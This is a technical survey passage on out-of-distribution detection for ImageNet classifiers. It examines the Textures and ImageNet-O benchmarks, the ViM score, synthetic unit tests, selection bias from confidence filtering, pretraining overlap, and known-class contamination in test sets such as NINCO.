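Textures is a demanding test for convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image and combine the responses layer by layer. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. They made images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People usually classified these images by shape, while the networks usually classified them by texture.

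If a network relies heavily on stripes to classify an image as a zebra, it could give a striped cloth a high zebra logit. MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score would then all tend to accept the cloth as in-distribution.

Wang and colleagues' results for BiT, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1K, are consistent with this. MSP had an FPR@95 of 76.7% on Textures, but the rate was nearly as high (73.7%) on OpenImage-O, which includes many ordinary objects. Texture reliance may therefore explain some of the errors on Textures, but the high error rate alone doesn't show that it does. A more direct test would compare networks that differ only in how much they rely on texture.

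### How ViM uses the discarded features

BiT's last layer turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits. A feature vector can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit, and such changes don't affect scores computed from the logits. For example, an image of cloth might have the same logits as a photograph of a zebra, but a combination of features that no zebra photograph produces.

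ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, is a post-hoc score that adds some of this missing information to the energy score. It has four steps:

1. Shift the feature vectors so that the last layer no longer needs a constant term. If its weights are W and its constants are b, the shifted vector is v(x) = h(x) + (Wᵀ)⁺b, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse.
2. Find the D directions that capture most of the squared length of the training images' shifted vectors. These directions span the principal subspace. Wang and colleagues used D = 1,000 for BiT.
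3. Split v(x) into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. The length of the outside part is the residual, r(x).
4. Multiply the residual by a constant α, which is the training images' average maximum logit divided by their average residual.

The product αr(x) is on the same scale as the largest logit, so ViM treats it as the logit of an extra class meaning "none of the above". The softmax probability of that class is the original score, with higher values meaning more OOD. Reversing the sign and dropping a transformation that doesn't affect the ranking gives

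s(x) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) − αr(x)

This is the energy score minus the scaled residual.

Suppose a network has three features and two classes. The first two features are the logits, the training features lie close to the plane of those two, and the third feature is the residual. Two images have the features (6, 2, 1) and (6, 2, 3). Their logits are identical, so both have an MSP of 98.2% and an energy score of 6.02. If the training images have an average maximum logit of 6 and an average residual of 1, then α = 6. The ViM scores are 6.02 − 6 = 0.02 for the first image and 6.02 − 18 = −11.98 for the second, so ViM can accept the first image and reject the second.

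Textures images do have large residuals, averaging 8.16 with BiT, compared with 5.04 for OpenImage-O and 4.65 for iNaturalist's plants. One plausible reason is that the principal subspace reflects the combinations of features that occur in photographs of objects. Fur, for example, usually appears with eyes, legs and a background. An image filled with one pattern activates a few features everywhere but lacks the ones that normally accompany them. Networks like BiT average each feature over all positions, so a pattern that repeats across the whole image can have an unusually strong effect.

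Texture images differ from ordinary photographs in the direction of their feature vectors, so their large residuals aren't explained by vector length alone. The evidence comes from an older score, NuSA, which measures what share of the feature vector's length lies in directions that affect the logits. Making the vector longer doesn't change this share, and Wang and colleagues found that NuSA had an AUROC of 95.5% on Textures with BiT.

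### Rankings on Textures and elsewhere

The table shows results for BiT. Wang and colleagues removed four Textures categories that overlapped with ImageNet classes, which left 5,160 images. They used the basic version of the Mahalanobis score.

| Score | Textures, FPR@95 | Textures, AUROC | OpenImage-O, AUROC | iNaturalist, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.7% | 79.8% | 84.2% | 87.9% |
| Energy | 73.9% | 81.1% | 84.8% | 84.5% |
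| Mahalanobis | 14.1% | 97.3% | 83.1% | 85.7% |
| Residual alone | 11.2% | 97.7% | 80.6% | 76.8% |
| ViM | 4.7% | 98.9% | 91.5% | 89.3% |

The residual alone ranked second of nine scores on Textures but last on OpenImage-O and iNaturalist. It does not use information about which class an image resembles, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this matters for iNaturalist, where a detector has to distinguish species by fine differences. ViM combines the residual with the energy score, which helped on all three datasets, but it still accepted 55.7% of the iNaturalist images, about twelve times the share it accepted on Textures.

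By contrast, MOS, the detector that sorts classes into broader groups, did better on iNaturalist than on Textures. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BiT for MOS and measured an AUROC of 98.2% on iNaturalist, well above ViM's 89.3%, but only 82.4% on Textures.

Wang and colleagues argue that a dataset with a single theme is easy to "hack", meaning that a method can do well by exploiting one property that its images share. As evidence, they compared the best AUROC on each dataset with the average over the nine scores. The difference was 10.5 points on Textures, 6.1 on iNaturalist and 5.6 on OpenImage-O. A large difference could also mean that a dataset tests a useful ability that only some detectors have. The residual's results are better evidence for their claim, because the residual alone nearly solves Textures but does worse than MSP on the other two datasets.

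Textures also gives unusual results for vision-language models, which learn to match images with text and can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight of these models with two scores. MCM takes the maximum softmax value over the similarities between an image and the 1,000 class names. NegLabel adds thousands of words from outside the class list and lowers the score of images that match them.

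| Score | Textures, mean FPR@95 | iNaturalist, mean FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| NegLabel, words from a general dictionary | 66.4% | 1.2% |

The extra words almost solved iNaturalist but made the result on Textures worse, probably because few of them describe patterns. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used the correct labels of the Textures images as the extra words, the mean FPR@95 fell to 7.5%. This shows that the models can recognise the patterns given the right words to compare them with, but it isn't a usable detector because it requires knowing the OOD categories in advance.

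### Results with newer architectures

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others, so they don't depend on small local filters the way convolutional networks do. If texture reliance came mainly from those filters, transformers should make fewer confident errors on Textures. Wang and colleagues' results for six networks give this idea only limited support. The table shows FPR@95 on Textures.

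| Network | Type | Pretraining | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | Convolutional | None | 76.7% | 73.9% | 14.1% | 4.7% |
| RepVGG | Convolutional | None | 72.6% | 83.0% | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| ResNet-50d | Convolutional | None | 64.4% | 75.3% | 28.2% | 20.6% |
| DeiT | Transformer | None | 64.5% | 64.8% | 77.3% | 73.0% |
| Swin | Transformer | ImageNet-21K | 51.9% | 51.6% | 49.2% | 38.5% |
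| ViT | Transformer | ImageNet-21K | 48.6% | 28.2% | 25.2% | 20.3% |

DeiT is the only transformer here trained on ImageNet-1K alone, so it is the fairest one to compare with the convolutional networks. Its MSP result is nearly the same as ResNet-50d's. Swin and ViT do better, but both were first pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K, so the architecture may not explain their better results.

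The architecture seems to matter more for ViM. DeiT and BiT have similar classification accuracy, 82.0% and 81.3%, but ViM accepted 73.0% of Textures images with DeiT and 4.7% with BiT. With DeiT, ViM accepted more of them than MSP did at this threshold, although its AUROC was slightly higher (84.4% compared with 82.0%). Adding the residual to the energy score lowered FPR@95 by at least 54 percentage points for each convolutional network, by 13 for Swin and by 8 for ViT, but raised it by 8 for DeiT.

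Wang and colleagues noticed that ViT beat BiT on most OOD datasets but was less impressive on Textures. They suspect this is because ViT's later layers keep more information about position than a ResNet's, a difference Raghu and colleagues had found in 2021. ViT would then still respond strongly to individual patches, which a texture image can supply without showing an object. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The size of the feature vector may also matter. ViT and DeiT have 768 features and 1,000 logits, so their last layer need not discard any direction, and the logits may already contain most of what the residual would add.

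More recent networks still mistake many Textures images for known classes. In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the best of 21 scores accepted 21.2% of the images with EVA02-L, a large transformer, though this is partly because some of the images do show known classes. The corresponding figure for ResNet-50 was 33.7%. On iNaturalist, the share of images accepted fell much further, from 31.4% with ResNet-50 to 1.2% with EVA02-L.

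### Plain colours, stripes and noise

A detector that rejects textures because they contain no object should also reject a blank image. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this with 17 "unit tests". Each test has 400 synthetic images of one simple kind, such as black, white, random stripes, blobs or noise. The images match real ImageNet images in size and file format. A detector fails a test if its FPR@95 is above 10%.

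Blank images also occur in practice, for example when a camera malfunctions or something covers the lens. The table shows the share of images that three scores accepted in five of the tests. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network.

| Network | Score | Black | White | Grey | One random colour | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, no pretraining | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.5% |
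| | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% |
| | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 0% |
| | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0% |
| ViT, ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46.0% | 0.5% | 0% |

With the ConvNeXt that had no pretraining, ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every black image, while MSP accepted none. But MSP accepted 60.5% of the striped images, which each had between 4 and 20 bands of random colours. This fits the idea that a pattern, unlike a blank image, can activate the features of a known class, though the acceptance rate doesn't show which classes the network predicted.

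Pretraining helped with only some kinds of image. With ViM and Mahalanobis, the pretrained ConvNeXt rejected nearly all images of one random colour but still accepted every black, white and grey one. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately, because an average over many kinds of image can hide a complete failure on one.

ViM's formula suggests how it could accept a blank image. Because of how α is chosen, the average ViM score of the training images equals their average −log(MSP), which is close to zero for a confident classifier (an MSP of 0.8 gives 0.22). If a blank image produces a shifted feature vector of zero, its residual and all 1,000 logits are also zero. Its MSP is then 0.1%, low enough for rejection. But its ViM score is log(1,000), or about 6.9, far above the training average, because ViM penalises unusual features through the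 residual, which is zero here.

The Mahalanobis score has a similar weakness. The squared distance between a training image and its own class mean, averaged over the training set, equals the number of features. An image whose features fall unusually close to a class mean therefore scores better than a typical photograph, even if the image is blank. Low pixel variance may have raised SVHN's likelihoods in much the same way. Bitterwolf and colleagues don't report where the features of blank images fall, so this is only a possible explanation for both scores.

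ViM and Mahalanobis each failed several tests with at least 21 of the 26 networks in the study. With BiT, however, neither accepted any images in the 17 tests, while MSP failed eight tests and accepted 76.0% of the images with horizontal stripes. ViM's best result on Textures was also with BiT, so for that combination, success on textures did extend to simpler images without objects.

For ViT, low error on Textures did not extend to blank images in the same way. Among Wang and colleagues' nine scores, ViM had the lowest error on Textures with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K. With a closely related ViT, ViM accepted every white image and nearly half of the grey ones. Mahalanobis was about five points worse on Textures but passed all 17 tests. A low error on Textures is therefore evidence that a particular network and score can reject natural patterns. Blank and artificial images also contain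 no object, but a separate test is needed to show whether the same network and score reject them.

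## ImageNet-O: test images selected because they fooled a ResNet-50

ImageNet-O is a set of 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet-1K's classes, selected because a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, confidently mistook them for known classes. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the set along with ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 photographs of known classes that the same kind of network misclassifies. The paper's results include vision transformers because its final version appeared in 2021.

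Before ImageNet-O, researchers had tested ImageNet classifiers on datasets such as Textures, scenes from Places365 and synthetic blobs. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that these images come from entirely different sources and differ from ImageNet photographs in many ways besides class. A detector could recognise some of them from local image statistics alone, as a simple model of pixel colours recognised images from several OOD test sets for CIFAR-10.

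ImageNet-O is meant to differ from ImageNet mainly in what the images show. For example, ImageNet-1K has a class for triceratops but none for the similar-looking *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which appears in ImageNet-O.

### Choosing the images

The selection had four steps:

1. Download ImageNet-22K, the parent collection of ImageNet-1K. Most papers call it ImageNet-21K. It has about 14 million images in roughly 21,000 classes.
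2. Delete the images that belong to ImageNet-1K's classes.
3. Run the remaining images through a ResNet-50 and keep those with a high MSP.
4. Pick clear, high-quality images from these by hand.

The first step addresses the problem of image source. ImageNet's creators collected both sets in the same way, so images of new classes from the larger set should differ in few other ways. Yang and colleagues later took the images for ImageNet-OOD from the larger set too, but did not filter them by confidence.

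Hendrycks and colleagues also limited the in-distribution classes to 200 of ImageNet's 1,000, which still cover most of its broad categories. The 200 include jellyfish, accordions, manhole covers and volcanoes. The classifier in their test chooses only among these 200.

Graduate students spent several months on the manual work for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. They memorised the class lists so they could notice when an image also showed something from another class. Their preference for clear images may have introduced another small difference between the ImageNet-O and ID images, because nobody selected the ID images for clarity in the same way.

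### An AUPR close to chance

The authors measured AUPR with OOD images as positives and MSP as the score. ImageNet-1K's validation set has 50 images per class, so the 200 classes supply 10,000 ID images. The chance level is the share of positives:

2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000) = 16.67%

AUPR can rise much further above the chance level of 16.67% than it can fall below it. In the worst case, a detector ranks all 10,000 ID images as more anomalous than any of the 2,000 OOD images. Precision at the kth OOD image is then k/(10,000 + k), which averages 8.8% over all the OOD images. That is only 8 points below chance, while a perfect result is 83 points above it, so an AUPR slightly below 16.67% can reflect a noticeably inverted ranking.

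The table shows some of the original results.

| Network | Training data | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K | 15.2% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet-1K | 15.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 16.2% |
| VGG19 | ImageNet-1K | 16.8% |
| DeiT-tiny | ImageNet-1K | 17.4% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet-1K | 18.0% |
| DPN-98 | ImageNet-1K | 21.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | ImageNet-1K | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | ImageNet-1K | 24.8% |
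| ResNet-50 | Places365, then ImageNet-1K | 14.88% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 21.86% |

DeiT-base, the best of these networks, covered only about a tenth of the distance from chance to a perfect score. Larger networks did better than smaller ones of the same design, and a better design could help as much as more data. Res2Net-152, which replaces the building blocks of ResNet-152, scored 5.9 points higher than ResNet-152, while pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K raised its score by 5.7 points.

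The ResNet-50 that scored 16.2% AUPR seems to be a new copy trained from scratch, not the one that filtered the images. This may explain why its result is so close to chance (16.67%). The filtering network gave every one of these images high confidence, so its own AUPR should be further below chance.

Other detectors did no better than MSP. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the maximum logit was slightly worse across more than ten networks, with AUPR falling from 16.1% to 15.8% for DenseNet-121. A network with an extra branch trained to estimate its own confidence had an AUPR of 14.3%. Training a ResNet-50 to predict image rotations as well as classes, which had helped with held-out CIFAR-10 classes, left AUPR at 16.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test ODIN because it needs OOD images for tuning.

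AUPR figures from later papers are comparable only if the ID images are the same. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) uses all of ImageNet-1K as the ID set. With the full validation set of 50,000 images, the chance level falls to 3.8%. An AUPR of 10% would then be well above chance, but in the original test it would be close to the minimum. Among the networks in the 2022 paper, DPN-98 had the highest AUROC and AUPR, but ResNet-101 had the lowest FPR@95.

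### How selection changes the ranking of scores

An OOD test set normally contains both images that a score handles well and images that it handles badly. ImageNet-O leaves out the images to which the ResNet-50 gave a low MSP, which MSP would have rejected correctly. This selection guarantees that MSP performs poorly with that network. Other scores also perform worse to the extent that they make mistakes on the same images.

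Suppose three scores each give an image either a high or a low value. All three give high values to 80% of ID images and to 200 of 1,000 candidate OOD images. If q is the share of OOD images with a high value, and ties count half, then

AUROC = 90% − q/2

With q = 20%, all three scores have an AUROC of 80%. A researcher then keeps only the 200 candidates with a high MSP. The second score's errors tend to occur on the same images as MSP's, while the third score's errors are independent of MSP's.

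| Score | High values among all 1,000 candidates | AUROC | High values among the 200 selected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 200 | 80% | 200 | 40% |
| Correlated score | 200 | 80% | 120 | 60% |
| Independent score | 200 | 80% | 40 | 80% |

After selection, three equally good scores appear to be spaced 20 points apart. Each score loses 40 points multiplied by the correlation between its errors and those of MSP, which is 1 for MSP itself, 0.5 for the second score and 0 for the third. Selection can even reverse a real difference. An independent score that was wrong about 400 of the 1,000 candidates would have an AUROC of 70% both before and after selection, so it would beat the second score on the selected images despite being worse on the full set of candidates.

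A new detector that outperforms MSP on ImageNet-O may be better at recognising unfamiliar objects, or it may only make different mistakes from MSP. Testing both detectors on OOD images chosen without regard to confidence would help show which is true.

In the simplest version of this argument, selection should hurt MSP the most, but the maximum logit did slightly worse. One possible reason is the choice of 200 classes. The maximum logit's usual advantage depends on groups of similar ID classes, such as dog breeds. The ID list for ImageNet-O has no dog breeds and few other such groups, so the maximum logit may have had little advantage, as on CIFAR-10.

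A confidence filter also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate images contain an object from a known class, and the network is highly confident about half of these but only a tenth of the others. The filter keeps 10 images with a known object and 98 without one. This raises the share with a known object from 2% to 9%, because the network is more likely to be confident when it recognises a known object. Careful manual selection can remove these images, but Bitterwolf and colleagues later found known classes in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images they could judge.

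### Networks that took no part in the selection

Hendrycks and colleagues knew that a test built around one network might be hard only for that network. They argue that the images transfer, meaning that they also cause errors in networks that played no role in choosing them. The original results support this. AlexNet and VGG19, whose designs are quite different from ResNet-50's, were both close to chance, and DeiT, which uses no convolutions, had an AUPR below 25%. ResNet-18 and AlexNet did worse than ResNet-50, so the images weren't unusually hard for the network used to select them.

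The ImageNet-O images affected both weaker and stronger networks than the ResNet-50 used to select them, so they must exploit something that many image classifiers have in common. *Natural Adversarial Examples* notes that filtered examples in language research, by contrast, often failed to fool even weaker models. Based on similar failures on ImageNet-A, the paper suggests that reliance on colour, texture and background may play a part.

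But transfer doesn't remove the selection effect. Nearly all the networks learned from the same ImageNet-1K images, and the main results all use MSP. If the networks' errors are correlated, images chosen to mislead one will mislead the others too. Transfer therefore shows that the networks share a weakness, but not how often unfamiliar images in general expose it. Hendrycks and colleagues give no AUPR for an unfiltered sample from ImageNet-22K, so their results can't separate the difficulty of new classes from the effect of choosing the hardest images.

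Rozumnyi and colleagues later tested eight networks on both ImageNet-O and the unfiltered ImageNet-OOD, taking the best of 21 scores for each network on each set. With ResNet-50, the best AUROC was 6.1 points lower on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-OOD. With the other seven networks, it ranged from 0.4 points lower to 2.6 points higher. We would expect this pattern if filtering mainly penalised the network design it used. However, ResNet-50 was also the only one of the eight trained only on ImageNet-1K, so its training data could be responsible instead. The comparison is also rough because ImageNet-OOD leaves out living things, so the two test sets cover different kinds of object.

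### Evidence from filtered language tests

The closest controlled study of this kind of selection comes from language research. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used AFLite, which repeatedly trains simple classifiers on the features of one model, the adversary. AFLite removes the test examples that these classifiers usually get right, leaving the ones that are hard for the adversary.

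One study used AFLite to filter four datasets with 18 different adversaries, and tested every model on every filtered set. This isolates the effect of changing the adversary, which is impossible with ImageNet-O because it exists in only one version.

Filtering made the tests harder for nearly all models, as Hendrycks and colleagues found with images. On MNLI, a dataset where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. None scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, the model used to select the test examples. Filtering lowered the adversary's own score more than the other models' scores. When a test was filtered with a model's own pretrained version, that model typically fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

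The ranking of the other models also depended on the adversary. Phang and colleagues suggest this is partly because once a filter has pushed all models close to chance, their scores are so similar that a few examples can change the ranking. The same caution applies to ImageNet-O's original results, where a point or two of AUPR separated many of the networks.

Five people had labelled each MNLI example, and stronger adversaries also left behind more of the examples on which these people disagreed. Some of those may be difficult, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. People also did somewhat worse on a filtered language dataset in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), though their scores fell much less than any model's. The paper acknowledges that a filter meant to remove examples with misleading shortcuts may also remove examples that are simply easy.

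These studies don't measure the effect in ImageNet-O, which was filtered differently. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest examples, a more extreme selection than AFLite's, which discards the easiest. But they also checked the selected images by hand, which should have removed some of the ambiguous ones.

Phang and colleagues still consider such tests useful, but recommend evaluating many models and not using the adversary to measure how hard a test is. They also suggest filtering with several different models at once. That would spread the penalty more evenly but still favour examples with doubtful labels, as every adversary they tried did. An OOD test set could extend this approach by using several scores as well as several networks, because filtering only by MSP would still disadvantage MSP, however many networks were used.

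### Pretraining on the source of the test images

Hendrycks and colleagues advised training classifiers only on ImageNet-1K's classes, because ImageNet-O "becomes trivial if models train on ImageNet-22K". All 2,000 test images come from ImageNet-22K, so a network trained on it may have seen the same photographs with their correct labels. It could then reject a *Tyrannosaurus rex* because it had learned to recognise one, and the test would no longer measure how it responds to classes it has not seen.

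Many strong classifiers now break this condition. Of the eight networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested in 2026, five had trained on ImageNet-21K's labels before being adapted to the 1,000 ID classes. Two more, DINOv2 and DINOv3, had learned from very large collections of unlabeled images. Only ResNet-50 clearly met the condition. The field has also relaxed its rules. Zhang and colleagues require OOD training and test images to come from separate classes, but make an exception for models like DINOv2 that have already learned from huge datasets.

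The warning was too strong for at least one common use of a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is adapting it to ImageNet-1K. In the paper's own experiment, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached an AUPR of 21.86%, up from 16.20%. The paper discounted the gain because of the overlap, but the test had plainly not become trivial. DeiT-base did better without the extra data.

The difference probably comes from what happens after pretraining. A classifier that keeps all its ImageNet-21K classes can reject an image by assigning it to a class outside the ID list. Adapting the network to ImageNet-1K replaces its last layer with one that has only 1,000 outputs. The network's features can still contain information about the other classes, but the detector's score may not use it.

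Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example of how large this gap can be. Their test set, NINCO, includes photographs of the Galápagos fur seal, which is often mistaken for ImageNet-1K's "sea lion". A vision transformer with ImageNet-21K's classes labelled 92% of these images as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. But the study's best detector on average, a pretrained transformer adapted to ImageNet-1K and combined with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of them as ID. Pretraining with a suitable class was evidently not enough to make the detector reject the animal.

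Bitterwolf and colleagues also looked for a general effect by dividing NINCO's 64 OOD classes into those that belong to an ImageNet-21K class and those that don't. If pretraining helps mainly by making OOD classes familiar, it should reduce errors more for the first group. They noticed no substantial difference between the groups in how pretraining changed the results.

Their detailed figures are more mixed. Seven of their networks were tested both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The table shows how many percentage points lower FPR@95 was, on average, with pretraining.

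| Score | Classes outside ImageNet-21K | Classes in ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Maximum logit | 13.2 | 23.2 |
| Energy | 15.9 | 31.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 21.2 | 13.5 |
| ViM | 21.8 | 17.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 17.0 | 14.1 |

For the three scores that use only the logits, the gain was nearly twice as large on classes that the pretraining data covered. With MSP and the energy score, this was true of all seven networks. For the three scores that use features, the gain was larger on classes that the pretraining data did not cover, a difference that an average over all scores would hide.

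This is a reason to take the warning seriously for MSP, the score used in the original ImageNet-O test, but it doesn't prove that familiarity caused the difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that the two groups differ in difficulty and size, and one has only nine classes. The versions with and without pretraining may also differ in other training details. Even so, every score in the table improved on classes outside ImageNet-21K, so familiarity can't explain the whole benefit of pretraining.

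NINCO is also a milder test of pretraining overlap than ImageNet-O. Only one of its 64 classes comes from ImageNet-21K, and most of the others were collected elsewhere, particularly from iNaturalist. A pretrained network may have been trained on the same kinds of object, but usually not on the same photographs, whereas with ImageNet-O it may have been trained on both. A small benefit from familiar classes on NINCO would therefore not rule out a larger benefit from familiar images on ImageNet-O.

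Error rates have not fallen unusually far on ImageNet-O, which suggests that familiar images are not the main reason for recent progress. The lowest FPR@95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues found on ImageNet-O fell by 74%, to 18.0%, between ResNet-50 and EVA02-L, a large transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. It fell by 72% on NINCO and 87% on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different collection. The comparison is imperfect because the known objects in some ImageNet-O images limit how far its error rate should fall, and the two networks differ in much more than their pretraining data.

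A cleaner experiment would pretrain the same network twice, once on all of ImageNet-21K and once without the classes in ImageNet-O, replacing those images with others to keep the amount of data the same. A third version could keep those classes but leave out the 2,000 test photographs, which would separate the effect of training on the classes from the effect of training on the test images themselves. Without such a comparison, papers that report results on ImageNet-O should state what data the network was pretrained on, and results from networks trained on ImageNet-21K should not count as evidence about classes that are new to the network.

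## Test images that contain known classes after all

Many objects from known classes got into ImageNet-O despite months of checking by hand. Other OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K have the same problem, often worse. This is partly because the class list is long and includes everyday things such as plates, poles and oranges, so a photograph of something else can easily contain one of them.

In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets for objects from the 1,000 known classes. They counted an image as contaminated if it showed any such object, even in the background, and ignored images they couldn't judge.

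| OOD test set | Source of the images | Share showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Places365 | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | An earlier ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
| Textures | Web photographs | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
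| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, a share near 25% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The figure for ImageNet-O also depends on the class list. Hendrycks and colleagues used 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes as ID, so an object from one of the other 800 contaminates a test that uses all 1,000 classes but doesn't contaminate their original test.

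The fault affects current benchmarks too, since OpenOOD v1.5 includes SSB-hard and the full Textures set.

### Overlapping names and incidental objects

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two ways known classes get into a test set. In categorical contamination, the image's original label matches a known class or a part of one. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class, and ImageNet-1K has "hay". Fungi, the largest group in Species, mostly coincide with ImageNet-1K's "mushroom". In incidental contamination, the label names an unseen class, but the photograph also shows a known object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a plate next to a table knife.

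Textures has both kinds. Four of its categories, "bubbly", "honeycombed", "cobwebbed" and "spiralled", match the ImageNet-1K classes for bubbles, honeycombs, spider webs and spirals. Wang and colleagues removed these four before testing ViM, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 20.0% of the remaining images, such as the zebras that often appear under "striped". Scaled to the whole dataset, the contamination rates before and after the removal imply about 1,440 and 1,030 contaminated images, so removing categories by name eliminated less than a third of them.

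Names are also unreliable within ImageNet's own hierarchy. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. A filter that removed every class above or below a known class in the tree would still miss "police dog". That class is neither above nor below any known breed, yet most of its photographs show German shepherds.

SSB has an "easy" set of classes, which are far from the known ones in the WordNet tree, and a "hard" set, which are close to them. The easy set was more contaminated with known classes (53.4%, compared with 41.6% for the hard set), so distance in WordNet is evidently a poor guide to whether a photograph also contains a known class.

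### How contamination penalises better classifiers

As with the dogs and cats in Tiny ImageNet, the test counts a correctly recognised object as an error and credits a classifier that rejects the image because it overlooked the object. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a vision transformer and a weaker ResNet-50, which both accept an image only if its MSP is at least 38%.

One photograph shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. The transformer recognised the pole, a known class, and accepted the image, which the test counts as a mistake. The ResNet-50 had low confidence in every known class and rejected the image, which the test counts as correct. In another photograph, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges. The transformer labelled the photograph "orange" with high confidence. The ResNet-50 wrongly labelled it "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was so low that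 the test again counted the image as correctly rejected.

The flying fox image is open to dispute, because someone who wants to know what the main animal is might prefer a rejection to the answer "orange". But ImageNet's own labels don't follow a main-object rule. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set and found that the original label usually reflects the search query that retrieved the image and often doesn't name the most prominent object. A classifier trained on such labels has learned to name things in the background. Removing disputed images from the test avoids the question, because an image with no known object anywhere is OOD whether the rule counts only the main object or every object.

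Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by comparing error rates on the original samples of 400 images with error rates on the images left after cleaning. The table shows FPR@95 for a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| OOD test set | MSP, original | MSP, cleaned | Mahalanobis, original | Mahalanobis, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 58.3% | 35.9% | 55.3% | 28.8% |
| Species | 63.5% | 40.1% | 57.8% | 29.1% |
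| Textures | 51.2% | 38.5% | 32.0% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet-O | 61.3% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 56.3% |

Cleaning the test sets roughly halved the Mahalanobis score's error rate on Places and Species but made little difference on ImageNet-O, where this network also accepts most of the genuine outliers as in-distribution.

Contamination can also hide differences between scores. With a vision transformer on Species, cleaning lowered MSP's error rate from 66.2% to 40.7% and the Mahalanobis score's from 49.5% to 16.3%, so the gap grew from 17 points to 24. More than 85% of the Species images that a strong detector was marked wrong for accepting contained known objects.

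The evidence that contamination changes which score ranks first is weaker. With one transformer, ViM did best on the older test sets and Mahalanobis did best on NINCO, the clean set that Bitterwolf and colleagues built. But on the cleaned samples of the older sets, the two scores tied at an average of 22.4%. NINCO also contains different classes from the older sets, and that difference may explain why Mahalanobis did better on it.

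### NINCO

NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues took 35 of the classes from Species, 7 from a food dataset and the rest from several other collections and websites. They chose classes that were varied and likely to be difficult. They point out that a random choice wasn't possible because nobody can sample from everything a classifier might encounter.

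They first checked each class against dictionary definitions, species records and Wikipedia. Then they inspected every image themselves and removed it if a known object was even partly visible or if they couldn't tell. They also removed images that didn't show the OOD object itself, such as photographs of animal tracks. To remind them of the 1,000 known classes, their screen showed a vision transformer's top five predictions for each image. This probably helped, but they may have been more likely to overlook a known object that wasn't among those predictions.

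Sometimes it was harder to decide what a known class included than to recognize what an image showed. ImageNet's creators searched the web with several keywords per class. For orangutans, they used three common names and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits the common names but not the scientific one. Bitterwolf and colleagues treat an animal as OOD only if it fits none of the keywords, so they don't count Sumatran orangutans as OOD.

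Seals required a similar decision. The northern elephant seal is not a "sea lion", partly because it has no external ears. Fur seals have external ears but are still a separate class, so NINCO includes the Galápagos fur seal. The study's best detector nearly always accepted images of this seal. A zoologically correct label can still depend on a distinction that few people could make from a photograph.

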